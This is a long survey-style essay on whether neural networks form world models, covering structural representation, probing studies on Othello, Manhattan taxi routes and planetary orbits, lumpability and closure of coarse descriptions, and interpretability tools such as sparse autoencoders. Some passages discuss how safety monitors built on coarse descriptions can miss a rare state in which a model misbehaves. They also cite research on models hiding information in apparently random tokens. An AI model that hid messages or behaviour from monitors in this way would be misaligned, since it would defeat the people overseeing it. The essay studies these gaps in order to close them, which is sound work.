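If a network has enough internal states, some relation among them will have the world's structure. For example, four states form 16 ordered pairs, counting each state with itself. Any set of these pairs is a relation, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among the states. Whatever the states are, one of these relations matches the north–south order of four cities, and another matches the order of four asteroids by mass.

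Isaac considers Newman's objection misguided. A mathematician may count any set of pairs as a relation, but scientists who claim an isomorphism have particular relations in mind. If those relations are distances between activations and distances between cities, and the city named in each prompt determines which activation is paired with which city, then the match can fail. Representational similarity analysis works this way, so the objection doesn't make a high score there trivial.

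Probes restore some of that freedom. To fit a linear probe for latitude, a researcher finds a direction along which each activation's score is close to the latitude of the city named in the prompt. Suppose the layer has 4,096 dimensions and the researcher fits the probe to 1,000 cities. Unless one city's activation is a weighted sum of the others, some direction reproduces all 1,000 latitudes exactly, and another reproduces 1,000 random numbers just as well.

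Testing the probe on cities left out of the fit removes this problem, because no direction can predict random numbers for new cities. Even then, the rest of the network might not respond to that direction. (Causal models of networks face a parallel objection, since a flexible enough mapping can make almost any model fit.)

### Relations that the system uses

The usual reply to Newman is that a structural match counts only if the system exploits it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to divide this condition into two requirements.

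*Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the internal relation. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to mirror some relation in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so the colours represent nothing.

*Success relevance* means that the system does better at its task because the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between the patterns, the match would not explain how the frog catches flies.

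Place cells in the rat's hippocampus are the standard positive example. Each cell fires mostly when the rat is in one location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network while the rat is not moving through those places and uses the links between cells to find a short path to a goal, so a rat with the wrong links would take worse routes.

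We can use these requirements to decide whether a map must copy distances. Suppose a network answers questions of the form "Is x north of y?" by subtracting one stored number from another and checking the sign. It stores 9 for Edinburgh, 8 for Newcastle, 2 for London and 1 for Brighton. The gaps between these numbers are not proportional to the differences in latitude, but the network answers correctly for all six pairs. Correcting the proportions would not change any answer, whereas swapping the numbers for Newcastle and London would make one of the six wrong. The network uses the order of the cities but not the distances between them. If its task were to estimate flight times, the distances would matter.

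Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that structural representations that meet the requirement of use also occur in plants, so they can't be what is distinctive about minds. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but not for someone interpreting a network, who only needs to know which relations drive the output.

A successful system may also have few parts that correspond to parts of the world. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares trained networks to lattice gas models, which simulate a fluid as points moving on a grid in discrete steps. Real fluids have no grid, but the simulation reproduces large-scale patterns of flow. Duede argues that, in general, there is no good reason to believe that a network's units and weights stand for individual aspects of what the network models. Part of his case is that networks are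 opaque, but opacity is only a reason to withhold judgment. Experiments can show that a particular network does have parts that correspond to parts of the world.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned similar ideas into three criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Her account concerns information rather than structure, but she also proposes testing for use by intervening on activations.

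Information alone can't separate correct representations from incorrect ones. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that shift the visual field. At first, the wearer may reach to the left for an object that is on the right. The wearer's internal states still carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, because each scene produces a different state. A probe trained on those states could locate the object correctly while the wearer kept missing it. Similarly, a probe could accurately decode information from a language model that still gets the answer wrong.

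*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that compares two pairs of faces and should answer "true" if the expressions match in both pairs or in neither. One part of the network carries information about whether the second pair matches, and the output depends on that part. If the part takes its "same" value when that pair's expressions differ, it is natural to describe the network as misrepresenting them as the same, which may help explain why it then gives the wrong answer.

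*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, the possibility of error, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that criteria tied to one task make claims about representation less general.

It still seems worth keeping the idea that a representation can be wrong, because it forces interpreters to specify what the representation is about. *Use and usability* points out that neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges carry information about many properties at once, and the same is true of most directions in a network. A direction that rises with the amount of Latin in a text could be a poor detector of law or a good detector of Latin. To decide, an interpreter has to ask how the rest of the network uses the direction, and which reading counts the network's mistakes as mistakes.

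### A board that the network never saw

Board games offer a clean test because researchers know the exact state of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of moves from the game Othello. It learned to predict legal next moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes misread about one square in five, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer misread fewer than one in fifty. Nonlinear probes misread about a quarter of the squares on an untrained network, so the reduction in errors came from what the network had learned.

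"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained on Othello games uses its internal representation of the board. It altered the network's activations until a probe read a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions then mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong property. Adding or subtracting the new probes' directions also changed the predicted moves as expected.

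This is strong evidence that the network has information about the board and uses it. The network's task was to find legal moves, which depend on the board, so tracking the board would help. But decoding one square at a time doesn't test whether the relations among the squares have counterparts in the activations. A network could store all 64 squares along unrelated directions, with no sign of which squares are neighbours, and still pass both tests. The results therefore show that the network has an accurate record of the board that affects its moves, but they don't show whether this record is a map in Shepard and Chipman's sense.

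### Colours, places and dates

Studies of ordinary language models come closer to testing relations. Williams reviews a 2021 experiment in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" to the models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared similarities between the resulting activations with similarities between the colours in CIELAB, a standard system that gives each colour three coordinates. The match was modest but statistically significant. This is direct evidence that the relations match, because the comparison did not depend on a direction found by a probe, but it does not show that the distances match.

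Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted linear probes to LLaMA-2 and Pythia activations for the names of places and events, and could decode locations and times at certain layers. Activity along some directions also followed the order of events, so an event between two others in time had an intermediate value.

The probe's output is a map, but distances on it are not distances between activations. Suppose two directions in a layer of 4,096 dimensions carry latitude and longitude, while the rest carry a city's language, size, football clubs and so on. A probe that reads only those two directions will recover the map well, even if the distance between the full activations for two cities is almost unrelated to geography. Gurnee and Tegmark's results show that a probe can decode coordinates and that some directions preserve order, but not that the layer as a whole is arranged like the globe.

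None of this shows that the models use the relations. Williams finds better evidence for causal sensitivity in a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on capital cities. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to the activation. Without that vector, the model would have output "Poland". Merullo and colleagues extracted the vector and added it while the model processed other prompts. An activation that would have led to "China" then tended towards "Beijing", and one that would have led to "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu".

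The effect was often partial, raising the capital's rank among possible outputs without putting it first, and in 37% of cases there was no effect. Still, one vector worked for many countries, which suggests that the step from country to capital is roughly the same in each case. The models might compute the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland, though Williams calls this a speculative extension of the findings. Even if it is right, the models would be sensitive to one kind of relation between activations, not necessarily to distance in general.

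### The world or the words?

A network's internal map might also match the world as a side effect of matching text. In a thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders. It becomes good at continuing their conversation, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word with one. Language models trained only on text seem to be in the same position.

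A system could mirror the relations between things without any contact with them. But the use of colour words has a structure that partly mirrors the structure of colours, and a model might exploit only the structure of the word use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes representation as an appropriate correspondence with features of the input data "(and hence the external world)". Williams's argument shows that, for a model trained only on text, the inference from the data to the world needs separate evidence.

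In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues came close to providing it. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with a city's true coordinates. They tested how well the models could then complete sentences about which country the city was in. Pushing away from the true location made the answers much worse, while pushing towards it made them slightly better. Both effects were statistically significant.

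The small improvement seems more informative than the large decline. Almost any big enough disturbance will damage a network's performance, but an arbitrary one is unlikely to improve it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the models were already performing close to their best.

Williams argues that the experiment is still incomplete because it changed only the match with geography. To identify which match the model uses, researchers would have to adjust the match with the real world and the match with patterns of word use separately. They can do this where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", its capital. If a model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, strengthening the match with that relation at the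 right layer should help the model more than strengthening the match with word use.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as helping. Williams holds that a model's task depends on which outcomes its training reinforced. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since people would keep writing that. Chen and colleagues' two models had only this kind of training, so Williams thinks their answers should have been scored by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true. He expects a different standard for models also trained on human ratings of their answers, because the raters reward truth directly.

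This last step is less secure than he suggests. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw" too. Training reinforces answers that the raters believe, and these can differ from the facts just as the statistics of text can. Ratings bring a model's task closer to the truth only where the raters know the truth or can check it.

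## When is a coarse description enough to predict what happens next?

A description can preserve relations and still be a poor basis for prediction. A street map, for example, shows which intersections are connected but not where a taxi will turn. Predicting a system from a coarse description alone requires predictive sufficiency. In snakes and ladders, the number of a player's square has this property because how the player got there doesn't change the odds for the next move. An exact test for predictive sufficiency exists, but a description can fail it badly and still be accurate on average. Experiments on navigation and planetary orbits suggest that neural networks can have the same problem, although later studies dispute what went wrong.

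### The exact condition

Suppose a system moves between detailed states in steps, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Let P(x → y) be the probability of moving from state x to state y. Someone then sorts the states into groups. The grouping is *strongly lumpable* if, for every pair of groups A and B, the total

Σ P(x → y), over all states y in B,

is the same for every state x in A. (A and B can be the same group.) The current group then determines the probabilities of the next group, and knowing the exact state wouldn't improve the prediction, either for the next step or for any later one.

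For example, suppose group A contains the states a1 and a2, and group B contains one other state. If the probability of staying in A is 0.9 from both a1 and a2, knowing the current group predicts the next group as well as knowing the exact state does. This holds even if a1 usually moves to a2 while a2 usually stays where it is, because moves within A don't change the total probability of staying in A.

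Now suppose that a2 stays in A with probability only 0.5, and that it makes up one in a thousand visits to A. Someone who sees only the groups will predict that the system stays in A with probability

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.8996.

This is wrong by 0.0004 in a1 and by 0.4 in a2. The average error is about 0.0008, which looks excellent.

If the average error is E and a state accounts for a share p of the visits, the error in that state can be as large as E/p. Here that is 0.8, so the average rules out almost nothing about a2. More data of the same kind doesn't help much unless someone looks inside the group. In 10,000 visits to A, the system should leave about 1,004 times, compared with 1,000 if a2 behaved like a1. Chance typically shifts the count by about 30. Failing to notice how a2 differs from a1 is a serious problem for a monitor if a2 is the state in which a model misbehaves.

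### Three kinds of closure

Many systems have memory, so their current state doesn't determine the probabilities of the next one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) therefore states the requirement in terms of histories. For a detailed process X and its coarse version Z, the paper defines three ways in which Z can be self-contained.

*Informational closure* means that the past of X is no better than the past of Z for predicting the future of Z:

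I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Because it is an average, near-closure has the same weakness as average accuracy. If the history of the groups contains no information about whether the system is in a1 or a2, learning the state reduces the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next group by only about 0.0007 bits. The coarse description is therefore almost closed, even though its prediction is off by 0.4 when the system is in a2.

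*Causal closure* compares two ways of grouping histories. The first groups histories of Z that give the same probabilities for Z's future. The second groups histories of X that give the same probabilities for Z's future. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every detail of X that affects Z's future is visible in Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. Despite its name, causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if X records the whole system or the probabilities stay the same under intervention.

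The simplest machine for predicting X groups X's histories into states according to what they imply for X's future. Z is *computationally closed* if merging some of those states gives the simplest machine for predicting Z. Summarising the process and then modelling the summary therefore gives the same result as modelling the process and then summarising the model. If Z depends only on the current state of X, informational closure implies computational closure. The converse is false, because the merged machine may lack a distinction that would improve predictions of Z.

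Rosas and colleagues apply lumpability to the machine's states. A strongly lumpable grouping guarantees all three kinds of closure. A *weakly lumpable* grouping, which works only for certain starting probabilities, guarantees only computational closure, and even this can fail if the states no longer occur with their usual frequencies. So a coarse description of the same system can be exactly right for one mix of inputs and wrong for another.

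Exact closure occurs in simple systems, such as a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, whichever molecules they are. With 40 molecules, the count has only 41 possible values, while the molecules have about a trillion possible arrangements, but knowing the exact arrangement would not improve predictions of the count.

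A coarse description is also enough for a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each of its n neurons is either +1 or −1, and its connections store m patterns, with weights w_ij = (1/n) Σ p_i p_j, summed over the patterns. Let Z_μ be the overlap between the current activity and pattern μ. The input to neuron j is then Σ p_j Z_μ, which depends on the activity only through the m overlaps. In a network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns, the five overlaps are enough to predict how they will change. This works because of how the designer chose the connections, and a network trained in the ordinary way is not guaranteed to have such a short summary.

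Closure alone doesn't make a description useful. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that merging every state into one satisfies consistency requirements of this kind, since the single group always leads to itself. Rosas and colleagues note that pure noise is also closed, because neither its own past nor anything else helps to predict it. Some measures of a coarse-graining, such as mapping entropy, don't test closure. Mapping entropy depends on how often the merged patterns occur, not on what follows them.

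### Renormalisation and separation of scales

A large trained network is unlikely to be strongly lumpable. It is more realistic to hope that the discarded detail has only a small effect on what happens next. Physicists use *renormalisation* to find out which details matter as a description becomes coarser. Each round removes some detail, for example by averaging, then rescales what is left so that it can be compared with the original. After several rounds, the physicist checks which quantities remain.

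Consider a long list of independent random numbers from the same distribution. Replace each pair with its sum divided by √2. The list is now half as long, and its distribution has changed as follows:

- The mean is √2 times as large. Physicists call a quantity that grows in this way *relevant*.
- The variance is the same, which makes it *marginal*.
- The skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, has shrunk by a factor of √2, which makes it *irrelevant*.

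After 20 rounds, each number summarises about a million of the originals, and the skewness is 1,024 times smaller. Lists that started with very different distributions now have nearly the same bell-shaped one, so the mean and variance are enough to predict typical totals.

Even here, the shape of the original distribution, which usually doesn't matter, affects the probability of a very extreme total. The bell curve can underestimate that probability many times over.

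*Separation of scales* is a stricter property, which rules out such surprises for a chosen quantity. Let X(c, d) be the value of that quantity when the coarse state is c and the discarded detail is d. Scales are separated, with tolerance ε, if

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for every coarse state c and every pair of details d and d′ that can occur with it. If X is the probability of the next group, strong lumpability is the case where ε is zero. In the example of a1 and a2, ε has to be at least 0.4, however rare a2 is.

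A useful bound is possible without exact closure. Suppose one of the 40 gas molecules is stuck to a wall and never moves. The number of molecules on the left is no longer quite sufficient, because the chance that it falls depends on whether the stuck molecule is one of them. But this changes the probability by only q/40, which is at most 0.025, and the limit holds for every arrangement, common or rare. (It applies to a single step, and errors can accumulate over many.)

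### What a guarantee for neural networks would require

In their February 2026 agenda, Greenspan and colleagues propose looking for bounds of this kind in neural networks. A coarse-graining procedure would take a set of features, a scale with a cutoff below which it discards detail, and at least one measurable behaviour with a permitted error. They want it to return a smaller set of features, ordered by how much each affects the behaviour, along with bounds on the influence of everything left out.

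Greenspan and colleagues want bounds because current interpretability tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or for features that people can understand, and neither goal limits what the discarded activity can do. Dangerous behaviour such as deception might depend on that activity. They cite research on language models that hide information in apparently random tokens, and on causal diagrams of features that are sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

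They would prefer a strict bound on every discarded component, but the guarantee they think is reasonably achievable is probabilistic. It would be a statement about how the components vary together, namely that, given the coarse description, the discarded ones have at most a small influence on the behaviour. The difference matters for safety because a bound that holds 99.9% of the time would still allow the error of 0.4 in a2.

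Most of the agenda is still conjecture. In physics, distance or energy provides an obvious scale along which to remove detail, but nobody has established an equivalent for neural networks. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of text over which a pattern extends and the noise level in diffusion-based image generators. They conjecture that training arranges a network's features in a hierarchy along such a scale. Their partial evidence is that activations vary very little along many directions. They don't know what principle should govern the rescaling step, or whether different networks settle into a few common patterns as physical systems often do.

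Low variance isn't good evidence that a direction is harmless. Greenspan and colleagues warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. They propose testing for these by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring whether the behaviour changes by more than the permitted error. This would be worthwhile, but it can only sample the possible disturbances, so it could miss a rare and damaging one. They expect strict guarantees to hold first in toy models, and accept that the guarantees may weaken in realistic systems.

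### Routes through Manhattan

Without such guarantees, researchers have to find the failures by experiment, and accuracy on the next step is a poor way to look for them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has space. When the columns are 1,000 rows tall, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

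They then trained transformers to predict the next turn of taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths through a map with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. The models did very well by ordinary standards. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

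Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models had the right states by comparing pairs of rides. They counted a model as accepting a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%. The *compression* test compares two rides that have the same destination and have reached the same intersection. The same continuations are legal for both rides, so the model should accept the same continuations for both. The *distinction* test compares rides in different states. It takes the continuations that are legal for only one of the rides and measures how many the model accepts for that ride but not for the other.

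| Training data | Legal next turn | Current intersection decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the models had not come close to recovering the street map.

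The problem appeared when Vafa and colleagues forced detours, replacing some of each model's turns with other legal turns that still left a route to the destination. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns at random, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 97% of its routes still valid when half the turns were replaced at random and 74% when three-quarters were. When they instead replaced three-quarters of the turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid.

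A driver can take wrong turns because the map is wrong, but also because they have lost track of where the car is, even with a perfect map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already restricted the test rides in the Manhattan task so that trouble planning long routes would not be mistaken for an incoherent map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the random-walk model. They found a direction in its activations for each intersection, and at one layer could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test for streets, they added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the model a legal turn and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They call this a highly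 faithful map, which seems fair for the intersections but a little generous for the streets.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in superposition, within a small part of the activation space. When the signal for the true position weakens, the model may act as if the taxi were at another intersection and choose a turn that is illegal at the real one. Removing the interfering activity from the part of the activation that encodes position reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure. This is good evidence that the interference causes many of the errors, because the researchers compared these changes with random ones of the same size.

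The signal was weakest, and the model unreliable, when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the states on ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test used for the reconstructed map. In the example of a1 and a2, the same shift would make the average error about 27 times as large without changing how either state behaves. The shift may also explain why Vafa and colleagues' comparison map looked so much better, since they scattered its errors at random instead of concentrating them in difficult states.

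Forced detours had a similar effect. The least likely legal turn usually leads away from the destination, so a series of them leaves the taxi far from its goal late in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn disturbed the internal position no more than an ordinary turn did.

They also question the compression test. They decoded the correct shared intersection from both rides in all 146 pairs of rides, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the rides the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is, and a low score doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the shared intersection.

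This is a strong reply to the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map. It doesn't answer the same claim about the shortest-path model, which had a distinction score of 0.20 and failed on nearly a third of its routes when 1% of turns changed. A good internal map also doesn't make the random-walk model's behaviour predictable, because assuming that its next turn is legal at the taxi's true position would still give wrong predictions in the states where the model fails to track that position.

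### Orbits and forces

The navigation tests changed which states came up, while Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the quantity the model had to predict. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions of new positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

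Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits and also gives the force on a planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A description can be sufficient for predicting positions without being sufficient for predicting forces.

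Vafa and colleagues tested which kind of description the transformer had learned by training it further on a few examples from a new task. If it had organised orbits by the quantities in Newton's theory, a few examples of the force should have let it work out the rest. They gave it 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the others poorly.

They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

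The comparison with that model isn't entirely fair. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, so a transformer that sees only positions has little information about it. This could account for some of the strange formulas, but not for the failure in our own solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the transformer should have been able to learn its effect from the examples of the force.

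Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, represented at the start of training by a random list of numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the transformer had to learn their order from data. In the trained model, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, which preserved the rough arrangement but lost the fine detail. They argue that without accurate positions the model couldn't compute the distances it needed to compute forces.

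This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model predicted positions almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues examined only the representation at the input, and acknowledge that it might store positions in a form that a linear readout misses. But the problem with the bins is real. In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to give an equally good map.

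Liu and colleagues then trained the model with continuous coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the earlier positions in each sequence so that the model would learn to tolerate its own small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions the model could use. With many, it fitted an ellipse to all of them, as Kepler did, but with only a few it came to represent forces, as Newton did.

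The effect of history makes sense in terms of predictive sufficiency. For a planet at position r, and a short time step Δt,

next r ≈ 2 × current r − previous r − GM Δt² × (current r) / |current r|³,

where M is the mass of the sun. If M is known, as it was in Liu and colleagues' simulations, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one, and earlier positions add nothing. But a model that can see earlier positions has another way to predict accurately, which is to continue the ellipse. Good predictions on orbits don't show which method it uses, whereas a task that involves forces can separate them.

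### States with the same next moves

If a network hasn't learned the true states, it may have grouped them by something simpler. Vafa and colleagues (2025) suggest that networks trained to predict the next token tend to group together states that allow the same next tokens. They tested this on Othello by training networks further on small sets of board positions, each with a made-up label. The networks were more likely to give two boards the same label when both allowed the same legal moves. When networks were instead trained to reproduce the whole board, the boards they got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones.

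This seems to conflict with the evidence that a transformer trained on Othello records the board and uses it to choose moves. But a network can store the details of the board in a form that a probe can read and still rely mostly on the legal moves when it learns something new. Training data also matters. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared a model trained on championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. The two looked similar when judged by probes and next-move accuracy. But when the researchers forced unexpected moves, the model trained on artificial games continued to play almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

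The Manhattan model has a similar organisation. Beckmann and colleagues sorted its intersections into 104 groups by which turns are legal, and found that 91% of intersections had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Many of the model's errors are therefore harmless at first. If it confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next turn will still be legal, and it may recover its true position before the confusion leads to an illegal turn.

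However, grouping intersections by their legal turns isn't lumpable. Suppose two intersections both allow north and east. Going north might lead to a crossroads from one and to a one-way street from the other. So the group determines which turns are legal now, but not which will be legal after the next move.

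## How do interpretability methods find coarse features?

Beckmann and colleagues could search a network for Manhattan's intersections because they had a list of them. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents, so researchers either choose a property and look for it or use an algorithm that proposes features from the activations alone. Both methods must fix the *grain* of the features, meaning how broad or specific they are. Researchers sometimes choose the grain deliberately, but it often follows from a technical setting such as the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder.

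### Labelled examples

In the simplest method, the *difference of means*, a researcher averages the activations from texts that have a property and subtracts the average from texts that don't. The result is a direction, the average shift in the activation that accompanies the property. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions for individual concepts this way. They recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

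A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations, but training chooses the direction. The usual method, logistic regression, looks for a direction w and an offset b such that

P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for activations h that have the property and low for the rest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to detect words that begin with it, and kept a fifth of the words for testing.

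These two methods can give different directions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and both rise with the length of the text. Two legal texts have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two recipes have (1, 1) and (3, 3). The difference of means is (2, 0). Along this direction, the legal texts score 6 and 10 and the recipes score 2 and 6, so no cutoff separates them. A probe can find the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length, so both legal texts score 2 and both recipes score 0.

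The probe's direction detects legal texts better, but the difference of means better describes how the activation changes when a text is about law. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), to a recipe's activation would also lower the second number, as if the recipe had become shorter.

In both methods, the labels determine how coarse the feature is. Labelling texts as "law" gives a broad direction, while labelling them as "French contract law" gives a narrower one. Neither method can find a property that nobody has labelled.

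### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first k components reconstruct the activations with the lowest squared error that any k fixed directions can achieve, and a smaller k gives a coarser description. Barez and colleagues trace PCA's use on language networks to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network and followed the path of its activations as it processed a sentence.

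PCA can't separate features that vary equally. Chanin and colleagues built a toy data set from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present in 25% of the activations and the others in 5% each. A feature of size 1 that is present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 for the common feature and 0.0475 for each rare one. If the features occur independently, PCA will find the common one first, but the other three have equal variance. Any three perpendicular directions in the space they span account for the same total variance, including directions that mix all three features.

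PCA also can't give every feature its own component when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. PCA can return only as many components as the layer has dimensions, so some components must combine several features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break such ties because it favours explanations that use few features at a time. For an activation a, it computes

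f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces the list of latents f, which is usually much longer than a. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so many latents are inactive. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active latent, scaled by the latent's value. These directions are the columns of W_dec, and together they make up the SAE's *dictionary*. Training adjusts both sets of weights and offsets to minimise

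‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, an SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. A dictionary of mixed directions would have needed several active latents where one was enough.

The penalty on activity makes latents' values too small. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to reproduce a feature of size x, the latent value f that minimises (x − f)² + λf is x − λ/2. Newer SAEs avoid this by penalising or fixing the number of active latents instead. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the *JumpReLU* design, in which a latent keeps its full value above a learned threshold and is zero below it. In a *TopK* SAE, only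 the k most active latents keep their values.

How coarse an SAE's latents are depends on the size of the dictionary and on how many latents can be active at once. For the language model Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents per token. Neither setting specifies which concepts the latents should represent, so researchers must inspect the trained latents to find out how broad they are.

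### Feature splitting

When a latent for "scientist" divides into latents for individual scientists in a larger SAE, researchers call it *feature splitting*.

Chanin and colleagues studied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They found that words beginning with L were split between two latents, one active when the first letter is lowercase and the other when it is a capital.

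To count such splits, they trained probes that could use only the k best latents, increasing k one at a time. They measured each probe's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it detects). If adding a latent raised the score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. Adding the second latent raised the score sharply for L but hardly changed it for N. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active latents.

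Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, because both "L" latents are easy to interpret, and someone who wants the broader feature can check whether either latent is active.

### Feature absorption

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general latent stays inactive on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

Chanin and colleagues' main example is the word "short". In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on every S word in a sample list except "short", which instead activated latent 1085, a latent that normally responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

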